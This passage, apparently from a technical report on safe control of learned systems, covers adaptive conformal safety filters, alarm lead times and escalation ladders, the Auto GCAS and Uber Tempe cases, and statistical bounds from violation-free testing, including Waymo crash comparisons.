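*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter, ACoFi, that uses this rule. A network trained by an approximate form of reachability analysis estimates from camera images how safe each command is. One step later, the system uses the new image to update that estimate, and the score is the amount by which the first estimate was too optimistic. The filter lets the task policy act only if its command still looks safe after the current quantile is subtracted from the estimate. Otherwise a learned backup policy takes over. If δ(t) falls close to zero, the quantile becomes infinite and the backup always takes over.

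Huriot and colleagues call the result "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". It limits the long-run share of steps at which the filter's bound is wrong. In one task they used δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Starting from δ(1) = 0.2, that share can differ from δ by up to 17/T over T steps, so the bound could be wrong at up to 37% of the first 100 steps.

Misses can also be consecutive. If 80 steps pass without a miss, δ(t) rises from 0.2 to 1, and it would take 25 misses in a row to bring it back to zero. At ten steps per second that is 2.5 seconds, longer than the vehicle takes to reach the wall from 30 m at 20 m/s. The miss rate also includes steps when the backup was in control. In a second simulated task with the same δ, the backup acted on 42% of steps, so an overall miss rate of 20% could mean that up to 35% of the task policy's steps were misses.

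The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of safety, not to actual collisions. The updated estimate comes from the same network as the first, so if the network fails to detect an obstacle, both estimates can agree and the filter records no miss. There is also no guarantee that the backup policy is safe.

The ACoFi filter improved on a fixed threshold in both simulated tasks. In the second, a car had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. With the task policy alone, the car spent 287 steps per run in states the network rated unsafe and reached 5.9 goals. With a fixed threshold, it spent 140 steps in such states and reached 1.2 goals. With ACoFi at δ = 0.1, it spent 20 steps in them and reached 0.8 goals. An adaptive margin therefore seems preferable to a fixed one for a designer with only a learned safety estimate, but the register should list the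 limit as monitored.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Method | Assumption | Type of guarantee | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened limits | The error bound holds in every state the plant can reach, and the tightened problem has a solution | The limit holds at every step | A larger error than the bound allows, such as 3 m/s² of braking when the design assumed at least 4 |
| Conformant model | The predicted set contains everything the plant does | The limit holds at every step | Any behaviour outside the set, however many tests the model has passed |
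| Verified barrier function | The plant follows the modelled dynamics, within any disturbance the proof allows | The limit holds at every step from the verified states | Model error beyond that allowance, or retraining the barrier function or a controller that the proof includes |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable | The error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, on average over calibration sets and situations | New conditions, a new policy, or an optimiser that selects favourable errors |
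| Adaptive conformal filter | The system can score each prediction one step later and update the margin | The long-run share of wrong bounds approaches δ or less | Missing updates; for actual safety, also a network that overlooks a hazard or a backup policy that fails |

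## Setting thresholds and escalation for monitored constraints

Many limits are monitored rather than enforced because nobody can bound the error of the forecast they rely on, or because the response depends on a person. A monitor can still prevent violations if it has a quantity to measure or predict, a threshold, a response, and enough time for the response to work before the plant violates the limit. The need for enough time is easy to overlook because an alarm can meet its specification and still come too late.

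### Lead time

Let T be the delay between the moment the vehicle crosses the threshold and the moment its brakes take hold. The vehicle covers a distance vT in that time and then needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the threshold must be at least

d = vT + v²/(2b)

If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m. An automatic response after 0.1 s adds 2 m, which puts the threshold at 52 m. A remote operator who responds after 2 s adds 40 m, which puts the threshold at 90 m.

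If the designer sets the alarm at 60 m and relies on the operator, the vehicle hits the wall even when the alarm sounds on time and the operator brakes 2 s later, as planned. Braking starts 20 m from the wall, and the impact speed is √(400 − 2·4·20), or about 15.5 m/s. The table shows how quickly the result changes with the delay.

| Delay before braking | Threshold needed | Result with the alarm at 60 m |
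|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 52 m | Stops 8 m from the wall |
| 0.5 s | 60 m | Just stops in time |
| 1 s | 70 m | Hits the wall at 8.9 m/s |
| 2 s | 90 m | Hits the wall at 15.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 110 m | Hits the wall at 20 m/s, before any braking |

The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general condition, in a logic that a theorem prover can check:

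2b(d − ε) > v² + (a + b)(aT² + 2vT)

Here a is the acceleration during the delay and ε allows for errors in the measured positions. If the policy is still accelerating at 2 m/s² while the operator reacts, the required distance rises from 90 m to 116 m.

T has to include the wait for the next check, the computation, the transmission of the alarm, the operator's reaction and the time the brakes need to build up force. It has to cover the worst case, not the average, as with a filter's computing time. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, timed a system that ranks a robot's possible motions with a learned model of their consequences. On the robot's own computer, the median decision took 590 ms, but one in a hundred took 870 ms or more. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels almost 6 m in the extra 280 ms. Their safety check, which uses fixed rules and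 no learned model, ran separately in 14 ms. For human responses, the conformal method from the previous section can turn recorded delays into a value of T that holds at a chosen rate, but only if the recordings resemble real alarms. Recordings from drills may not, because the operators know that an alarm is coming.

### When a monitor enforces the limit

By the earlier test, a monitor enforces its limit if its threshold lies inside the fallback's recoverable set, the response is automatic, and someone has proved that the fallback works. Automatic braking at 52 m meets all three conditions, provided the brakes deliver 4 m/s². The operator's alarm at 90 m does not, because it relies on a person, who may respond late or not at all.

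Engineers call the automatic version run-time assurance. A monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted one when necessary. A popular rule is to simulate the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switch if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, use a plant with three states to show that this rule can fail. In the starting state, the trusted controller would keep the plant where it is, while the untrusted one would move it to a middle state, from which both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A one-step simulation reaches only the middle state, which is not itself unsafe, so the monitor lets the untrusted controller continue until the violation is unavoidable.

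Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because any fixed horizon fails if the chain of doomed states between the middle state and the unsafe one is long enough. In the vehicle example, if the policy holds 20 m/s, a one-second forecast does not predict a collision until the vehicle is 20 m from the wall, and full braking from there still ends in an impact at 15.5 m/s. A 2.5 s forecast is just long enough at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s it triggers 75 m from the wall, when the vehicle needs 112.5 m to stop, and the impact speed is 17.3 m/s.

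Miller and colleagues prove that switching is safe if the plant starts in the recoverable set and the untrusted controller may act only when the next state is also in that set. Model predictive shielding is based on this rule. The rule causes some unnecessary switching. Because the fallback can only brake, it would take over 50 m from the wall, even if the untrusted controller could still steer around the wall safely from 30 m.

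The paper's simulations are weaker evidence than its counterexample. Two lookahead rules, one based on simulation and one on computed sets of reachable states, violated the limit in three tests, all in a cruise-control task. Miller and colleagues find this unsurprising given the counterexample, but they report using a hand-derived recoverable set for that task, which should have prevented violations. The altered starting positions and speeds may have put the vehicle outside that set, but the paper does not examine this. No violations occurred in the other scenarios, where the rules checked only for unsafe states.

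Their remedy is to learn the switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for violations so large that the best possible rule is provably safe whenever a safe rule exists. The learned rule had no violations in the tests, and in most scenarios it left the untrusted controller in control more often. But the theorem covers only the best possible rule, and the researchers chose their networks by testing them, so a limit that relies on such a switch is still monitored rather than enforced.

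### A working case: Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up, and the instructor, flying nearby, called three times over the radio. The unconscious pilot could not respond to any of these alarms. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

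According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began, and starts the recovery if that path meets the terrain plus a buffer. The threshold therefore depends on what the fallback can still achieve, as the recoverable-set rule requires, and not on where the pilot's current course leads. The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and which resembles what pilots learn in training. The system gets terrain data from a digital database and the aircraft's position from GPS, according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop it.

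Preventing collisions ranked third among the requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The recovery must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt it, reduce its safety buffers for low flying, or switch it off.

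In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late a recovery should start. They measured the time available, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 s. A recovery that starts with less than 1.5 s available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

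At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 30 m in 1.5 s, which brings the total to 80 m when added to the 50 m stopping distance. If drivers felt the same way as pilots, automatic braking could start anywhere between 52 and 80 m without annoying them. The 90 m alarm that a slow operator needs would sound before an alert operator saw any reason to brake.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the second count may be more recent. Technicians were still maintaining the system on F-16s in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

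AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which the pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, which implies that it cannot prevent all of them. A constraint register could list "no contact with the ground" as enforced only for states where the system is active and someone has shown that its manoeuvre clears the terrain. The entry would have to list the exclusions, including when the system is switched off.

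### False alarms and missed events

An earlier threshold leaves more time to respond but produces more false alarms. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the way is much worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare the event is. The collision predictor in Zhong and colleagues' system missed 14% of collisions in its test data. Collisions made up about 11.4% of one test set, a high share because the researchers had collected failures from a deliberately under-trained policy. If the predictor also raised a false alarm on 5% of safe motions, then among 1,000 motions like those in the test set it would flag 98 of 114 collisions and 44 of 886 safe motions,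 so 69% of its alarms would be real.

In use, perhaps one motion in 1,000 would lead to a collision. Among 100,000 motions, the same predictor would flag 86 of 100 collisions and 4,995 safe motions, so only 1.7% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.1%. An operator who learns that 98 alarms out of 100 are false will probably respond more slowly to the next one, which increases T.

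Frequent checking increases the number of false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. The designer can require several consecutive detections before the alarm sounds, but waiting for five of them takes up to half a second. A system moving at 20 m/s travels up to 10 m in that time, so the threshold has to be set 10 m farther from the limit.

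If the monitor outputs a probability p of a violation, the costs of the two errors suggest where to set the threshold. Responding is worthwhile when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of an unnecessary response and C_miss is the cost of a missed event. If a collision costs 1,000 times as much as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever p exceeds about 0.1%.

A 0.1% threshold works only if a predicted collision probability of 0.1% means one collision in 1,000 motions. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, adding a training term for calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates from 14 to 4 percentage points. The predictor's ability to rank dangerous motions above safe ones barely changed, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the improvement. A gap of 4 points is still 40 times the threshold. The gap may be smaller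 at very low probabilities, but a designer would have to measure it there.

### Monitoring the limit, the model and the inputs

A limit monitor tracks the quantity that must stay in bounds, such as a vehicle's distance to a wall minus its stopping distance. It calculates this margin from a model and sensor readings, and either can fail without changing the calculated margin. Separate monitors can check the model and the sensor readings.

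A model-validity monitor continues conformance testing while the plant runs. If the vehicle commands 2 m/s² of gentle braking but slows at only 1.6 m/s², its brakes are probably 20% weaker than the model assumes. The controller can then plan for 4 m/s² instead of 5 and move its automatic threshold from 42 to 52 m, well before an emergency. The monitor can miss problems that appear only under hard braking, such as a wet road that limits deceleration to 3 m/s² but leaves gentle braking unaffected.

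An input monitor checks whether the measurements resemble the network's training data. One common signal is disagreement between predictions. The chiller controller used this disagreement as its margin, and Zhong and colleagues use it to steer their system away from motions with uncertain results. The predictions can all be wrong together, but the signal is still useful because a new building or different lighting can invalidate the limit monitor's calibration, and the limit monitor cannot detect this.

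| What the monitor checks | Example for the vehicle | Suitable response | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | Distance to the wall minus stopping distance | Brake | Errors in the measured distance or the assumed braking |
| The model | Measured deceleration against commanded deceleration | Plan for weaker brakes and drive more slowly | Faults that appear only under hard braking |
| The inputs | Difference between the camera image and the training images | Slow down and use a fallback that does not need the camera | Ordinary-looking images that the network misreads |

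In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) divide monitors by where a fault begins. Data monitors check sensor and actuator signals, network monitors check for delays and corrupted messages, and functional monitors check whether a controller's output fits its input. They apply this scheme to a simulated emergency braking system, which uses radar and camera data to estimate the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. Every braking stage uses that estimate, so an error can delay them all. A data monitor near the sensors can catch the error before the controller acts on it.

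The right response to a failed check depends on the plant. If the inertial navigation system of an F-16 fails, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so it must not activate. The pilot then flies without its protection and needs to know that. A ground vehicle with a failed sensor can usually slow down instead.

### The escalation ladder

When the first response does not resolve the problem, the system needs another one. Zhong and colleagues define four steps for a robot whose safety rules have rejected every candidate motion:

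1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the operating conditions.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which the rules accepted at least one motion.
3. Replan, with more candidates, greater variety and a shorter horizon.
4. Call a person to operate the robot remotely, and save the recorded data for analysis.

The robot stops before it requests help, so a slow answer delays the task but does not cause a collision. The robot must therefore never enter a state from which it cannot stop, and one of the safety rules checks this before each motion.

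Stopping is unsafe for some plants. An aeroplane can fly a holding circle instead, and the chiller plant went back to its rule-based program. The designer also has to decide when the policy may take over again. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. An unlatched system can switch rapidly at the boundary, which wears out actuators. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

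Some escalation ladders start with a warning to a person. The braking system that Gautham and colleagues studied first warns the driver. If the driver brakes too little or not at all, the system applies two levels of partial braking and then full braking. Each step must begin early enough to leave room for the next. If the vehicle gives its operator 2 s before braking automatically at 52 m, the warning has to come at 92 m. The operator alone requires 90 m, so the automatic backup adds only 2 m.

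A log should record how often the system reaches each step, because otherwise a robot that stops constantly would look very safe. Zhong and colleagues ask for these rates, although their published results combine the steps into a single fallback rate. The table shows four of their configurations, each tested in 600 simulated episodes of household-style manipulation.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback used |
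|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| With a one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| With the full set of safety rules | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| With the safety rules and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

The safety rules greatly reduced collisions, but the robot got stuck more often until the learned ranking helped it choose among the permitted motions. Even the best configuration needed a person's help in 12% of episodes. At that rate, a fleet of 50 such robots, each doing 100 tasks in an eight-hour day, would call for help 600 times a day, or 75 times an hour. Staffing planners need that number, and a rising rate could also be an early sign that conditions have changed.

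Escalation can continue after the plant has reached a safe state. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes limits on how long people can suspend automated control of buildings, power grids or traffic signals. A duty engineer could do so for up to four hours, a city official for 72 hours and a civic board for 30 days. The engineer's stop would have to be logged and reviewed. Mushkani tested the scheme only in simulation, but it would be sensible to include a time limit and a named person in any plan that lets people switch a controller off.

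### When the response is a person

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle was travelling at about 20 m/s, the speed in the running example, with one operator on board to supervise it. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and cameras. (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

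| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
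| 0.2 s | An alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian about 107 m away, early enough for the vehicle to stop. The automated system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and stop the vehicle in about 28 m, which left roughly 4 s to recognise the danger and respond. That time passed without a response because the monitor depended on predicting her path. The software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

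The threshold was also too high. The system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. Both limits were also the maximums the system was allowed to apply, so by the time it detected an emergency, automatic braking could no longer prevent the collision and the vehicle was outside the recoverable set of the automatic response. The vehicle could brake at about 9 m/s², but only the operator could brake that hard.

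Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the vehicle covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m. The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began, and less than 4 m remained when the alert sounded. The system was also not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact. The vehicle struck the pedestrian at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

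The operator then had to notice the danger unaided. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her distraction as the probable cause. They also described such distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera. It also disabled the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible radar interference.

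Operators with a right to intervene, like those at Google's data centres, can therefore use it reliably only if they are paying attention. If nothing alerts them, the delay T includes the time they spend looking elsewhere. The operator in Tempe looked down for about five seconds. For the vehicle in the running example, five seconds of inattention followed by a two-second response would require a threshold of 190 m.

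Uber changed each part of this arrangement before it resumed testing or soon afterwards. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and could brake to soften an impact. Uber gradually removed the suppression and left the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on. It told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than 4 s before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber also put a second operator back in the vehicle and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, so that distraction would also set off an alarm.

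## What a test without violations shows

Uber's test vehicles had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one killed a pedestrian there. A long record without violations is evidence that violations are rare, but how rare we can conclude they are depends on the number of independent trials in the record.

### The bound for zero violations

Let p be the probability that an episode, meaning one complete run such as an approach to the wall, contains a violation. If the episodes are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every p that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

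p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a particular side effect. The table shows how many violating episodes the bound would allow in a year with 10,000 episodes.

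| Episodes without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violating episodes allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01 |

A vehicle that completes 3,000 test approaches without touching the wall could still hit it ten times a year. It may also never hit it, because the test gives only an upper bound on the collision rate. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) makes the same point with a landing controller. Ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 both give a success rate of 100%, but the second result rules out a much wider range of failure rates. Even 50,000 independent trips without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about one in 17,000 trips.

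The 95% describes the procedure. Whatever the true rate is, the calculated bound falls below it in at most 5% of tests.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to tests with any number of violations. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to policies that a customer can test but not inspect. Showing a rate of at most 1% takes 299 episodes with no violations, 473 with one or 628 with two. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If a team plans 299 episodes but extends the test to 473 after seeing one violation, a policy with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass at either point.

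GS and colleagues also count an episode as a failure if the policy does not complete its task. Otherwise a vehicle that never moved would pass the wall test. The test can count only the violations its equipment detects. If the equipment misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

### Counting independent trials

A test of 300 episodes, each with 1,000 time steps, covers 300,000 steps. If those steps were independent, finding no violations would suggest that at most one step in 100,000 breaks the limit. But a wet road or a faulty sensor affects every step of an episode. If every violation lasted a whole episode, the same result would be compatible with violations in 1% of all steps, a thousand times as many.

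Episodes can also depend on each other. Suppose a team makes 30 test stops a day for ten days, and the weather and brake condition determine whether a day's stops succeed. The team has 300 stops but only ten independent trials, so the bound is 26% instead of 1%. This dependence is easy to avoid in simulation. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode and draw new noise, so nothing carries over.

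Training is also random, so a policy retrained from a different seed may behave differently. A test of one policy supports a claim about that policy only. A claim about the training method matters if a company trains a new policy for every site, and for that claim each training run counts as one independent trial. Three safe policies from three seeds cannot rule out that 63% of training runs produce an unsafe policy, and ten safe policies cannot rule out 26%. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) sensibly gives separate results for three controllers trained from different seeds and limits the chance that any of its bounds is wrong, without extending the result to controllers from other seeds.

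### Choosing a policy on its own test

Training usually saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the team picks the best. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 episodes without a violation. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the team then reports only a checkpoint that passed, the test doesn't justify 95% confidence that its violation rate is below 1%.

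One remedy is to make each test stricter. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) describes a planner that checks many candidate policies and uses the Šidák correction, which sets the error probability of each of m independent tests to

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

where δ is the permitted error for all of them together. With 20 tests and δ = 5%, each test may be wrong only 0.26% of the time. Each checkpoint then needs 594 clean episodes, or 11,880 in total.

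Separating selection from testing usually takes fewer trials. The procedure in *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing* (2026) chooses a controller on development data, freezes it, and assesses it once on trials not used in the choice. The final test then needs only 299 episodes without a violation to show a violation rate of at most 1%, however many candidates the team compared earlier. If the controller fails and the team repairs it, the retest is a second attempt and needs its own share of the error probability.

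### Updating the policy after the test

An update creates a new policy, so the old policy's violation-free test results do not apply to it. Testing each update at 95% confidence is still not enough. If 20 successive updates were all unsafe and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, divide a fixed error budget among all future tests. In the simplest version, successive tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of the budget. These fractions add up to 1, so the total error stays within the budget however many updates follow. With a budget of 5%, the first test can have up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Under this schedule, showing a violation rate of at most 1% would take 368 episodes without a violation for the first update and about 1,470 for the 365th.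 After a year, a controller that retrains every night, like the one at the chiller plant, would need that many new episodes every day, which is more than most real plants could supply.

Their full method, Dejavu, makes better use of the budget. When a test approves a policy, the next test receives that test's share of the budget, and when a test rejects a policy, the next test can reuse the recordings. Dejavu also uses recordings of the current policy to evaluate a new one before it controls the real plant. Suppose the current policy brakes hard half the time in some state and the new one would do so 80% of the time. A recorded step with hard braking in that state then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and a step without it counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. Dejavu multiplies these weights along each episode and uses the weighted average of the recorded costs to estimate the new policy's average cost.

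The test uses only real recordings, so the guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of the simulator in which the new policy trained. However, the two policies must be similar. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps produces a weight of almost 14,000, so a few recordings would dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights, but when the cap lowers a weight, it makes the new policy look safer than it is. The current policy must also sometimes choose every command that the new one might choose, which a fixed rule-based program does not do. Like constrained training, the guarantee limits an average cost, so it permits individual runs with many violations.

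### When test conditions differ from use

A simulator can supply 3 million independent episodes, but they measure only the violation rate in the simulator. Suppose 2% of its roads are wet, and the vehicle hits the wall on one in ten wet approaches and never on a dry one. The simulated violation rate is then 0.2%. A test of 300 simulated approaches would have a 55% chance of showing no violations, which would give an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate. In a town where 30% of approaches are wet, the vehicle would hit the wall on 3% of all approaches.

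In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026), an algorithm learns a range of plausible plant models from recorded data and can generate any number of test scenarios from them. The resulting bound is on the probability of a violation under those models. Running more scenarios brings the bound closer to that probability but does not test whether the models match the plant.

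GS and colleagues address part of the problem by repeating their test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise. They accept the policy only at the levels where the upper bound is low enough, which produces a map of acceptable conditions. But each bound can be wrong, and with 100 noise levels and 90% confidence at each, about ten could be too low. The map also covers only the kinds of disturbance they simulated.

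### The evidence from driving

Driving illustrates how much testing it takes to estimate the rate of a rare outcome. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to be driven to show, with 95% confidence, that they match or beat the 2013 safety record of American drivers.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
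|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The entry of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

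Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
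|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These data are enough for all three outcomes because the differences are large. The fleet had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Detecting a 20% improvement would have taken many more miles. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. By Kalra and Paddock's national figure, even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and a single death would raise that to about 435 million.

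Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles. At the local human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would average 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time. The upper bound on Waymo's rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, because the fleet drove 67 million miles there and human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over that distance.

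The comparison also depends on which crashes are reported. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, while human drivers never report many minor crashes to the police. The company therefore raises its estimate of the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, in which the reduction was 80% for crashes with injuries but 55% for police-reported crashes.

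The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American insurers' research body, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that its researchers judged which reported crashes would probably have led to a police report, and counted 64 by driverless Waymo vehicles in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to explain the whole result, since different analysts using a different definition of a crash also found a large reduction.

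Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each release, so neither comparison measures the current software on its own. A new fault in a recent release would barely change the total. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury before its own record could show that it causes such injuries no more often than human drivers do.

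The surface-street results also do not cover freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not rule out a problem in conditions those miles did not include. They also cannot rule out problems in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

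### Searching for failures

Random testing is inefficient at finding rare faults. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, a tester has to run about 10,000 episodes to see one failure. Adversarial testing uses an algorithm to search for conditions in which the policy fails, and boundary-focused testing searches for the conditions that separate success from failure. For the vehicle, a test in which it starts braking 200 m from the wall on a dry road reveals little, so the algorithm soon moves to wet roads, delayed sensors and late braking.

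Such a search helps designers because they can repair the failures it finds. For an enforced limit, a single violation within the stated assumptions proves that the argument or the software contains a mistake. But the share of search runs that fail is not the failure rate in normal use. Suppose a search makes 100 approaches on ice, with 40 collisions, and 100 on dry road, with none. The raw failure rate is 20%. If only one approach in 1,000 is icy in normal use, ice would cause collisions in about 0.04% of approaches. The collision rate on dry roads is then the larger uncertainty, because 100 runs without a collision only show that it is at most 3%.

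A search that finds no violations does not give the 3/n bound, because its runs are not a random sample of normal operation. To estimate the violation rate in operation, the tester must either run separate episodes sampled from normal conditions or weight each search run by how common its conditions are in use. Repeating the failed runs after a repair shows only whether those failures are gone.

### DEPLOY-RL: a search followed by a decision

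*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a boundary search to decide whether a trained policy should go into service. The paper tests the method on simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which specifies the mix of conditions the policy will face and the highest acceptable failure probability, here 5%.

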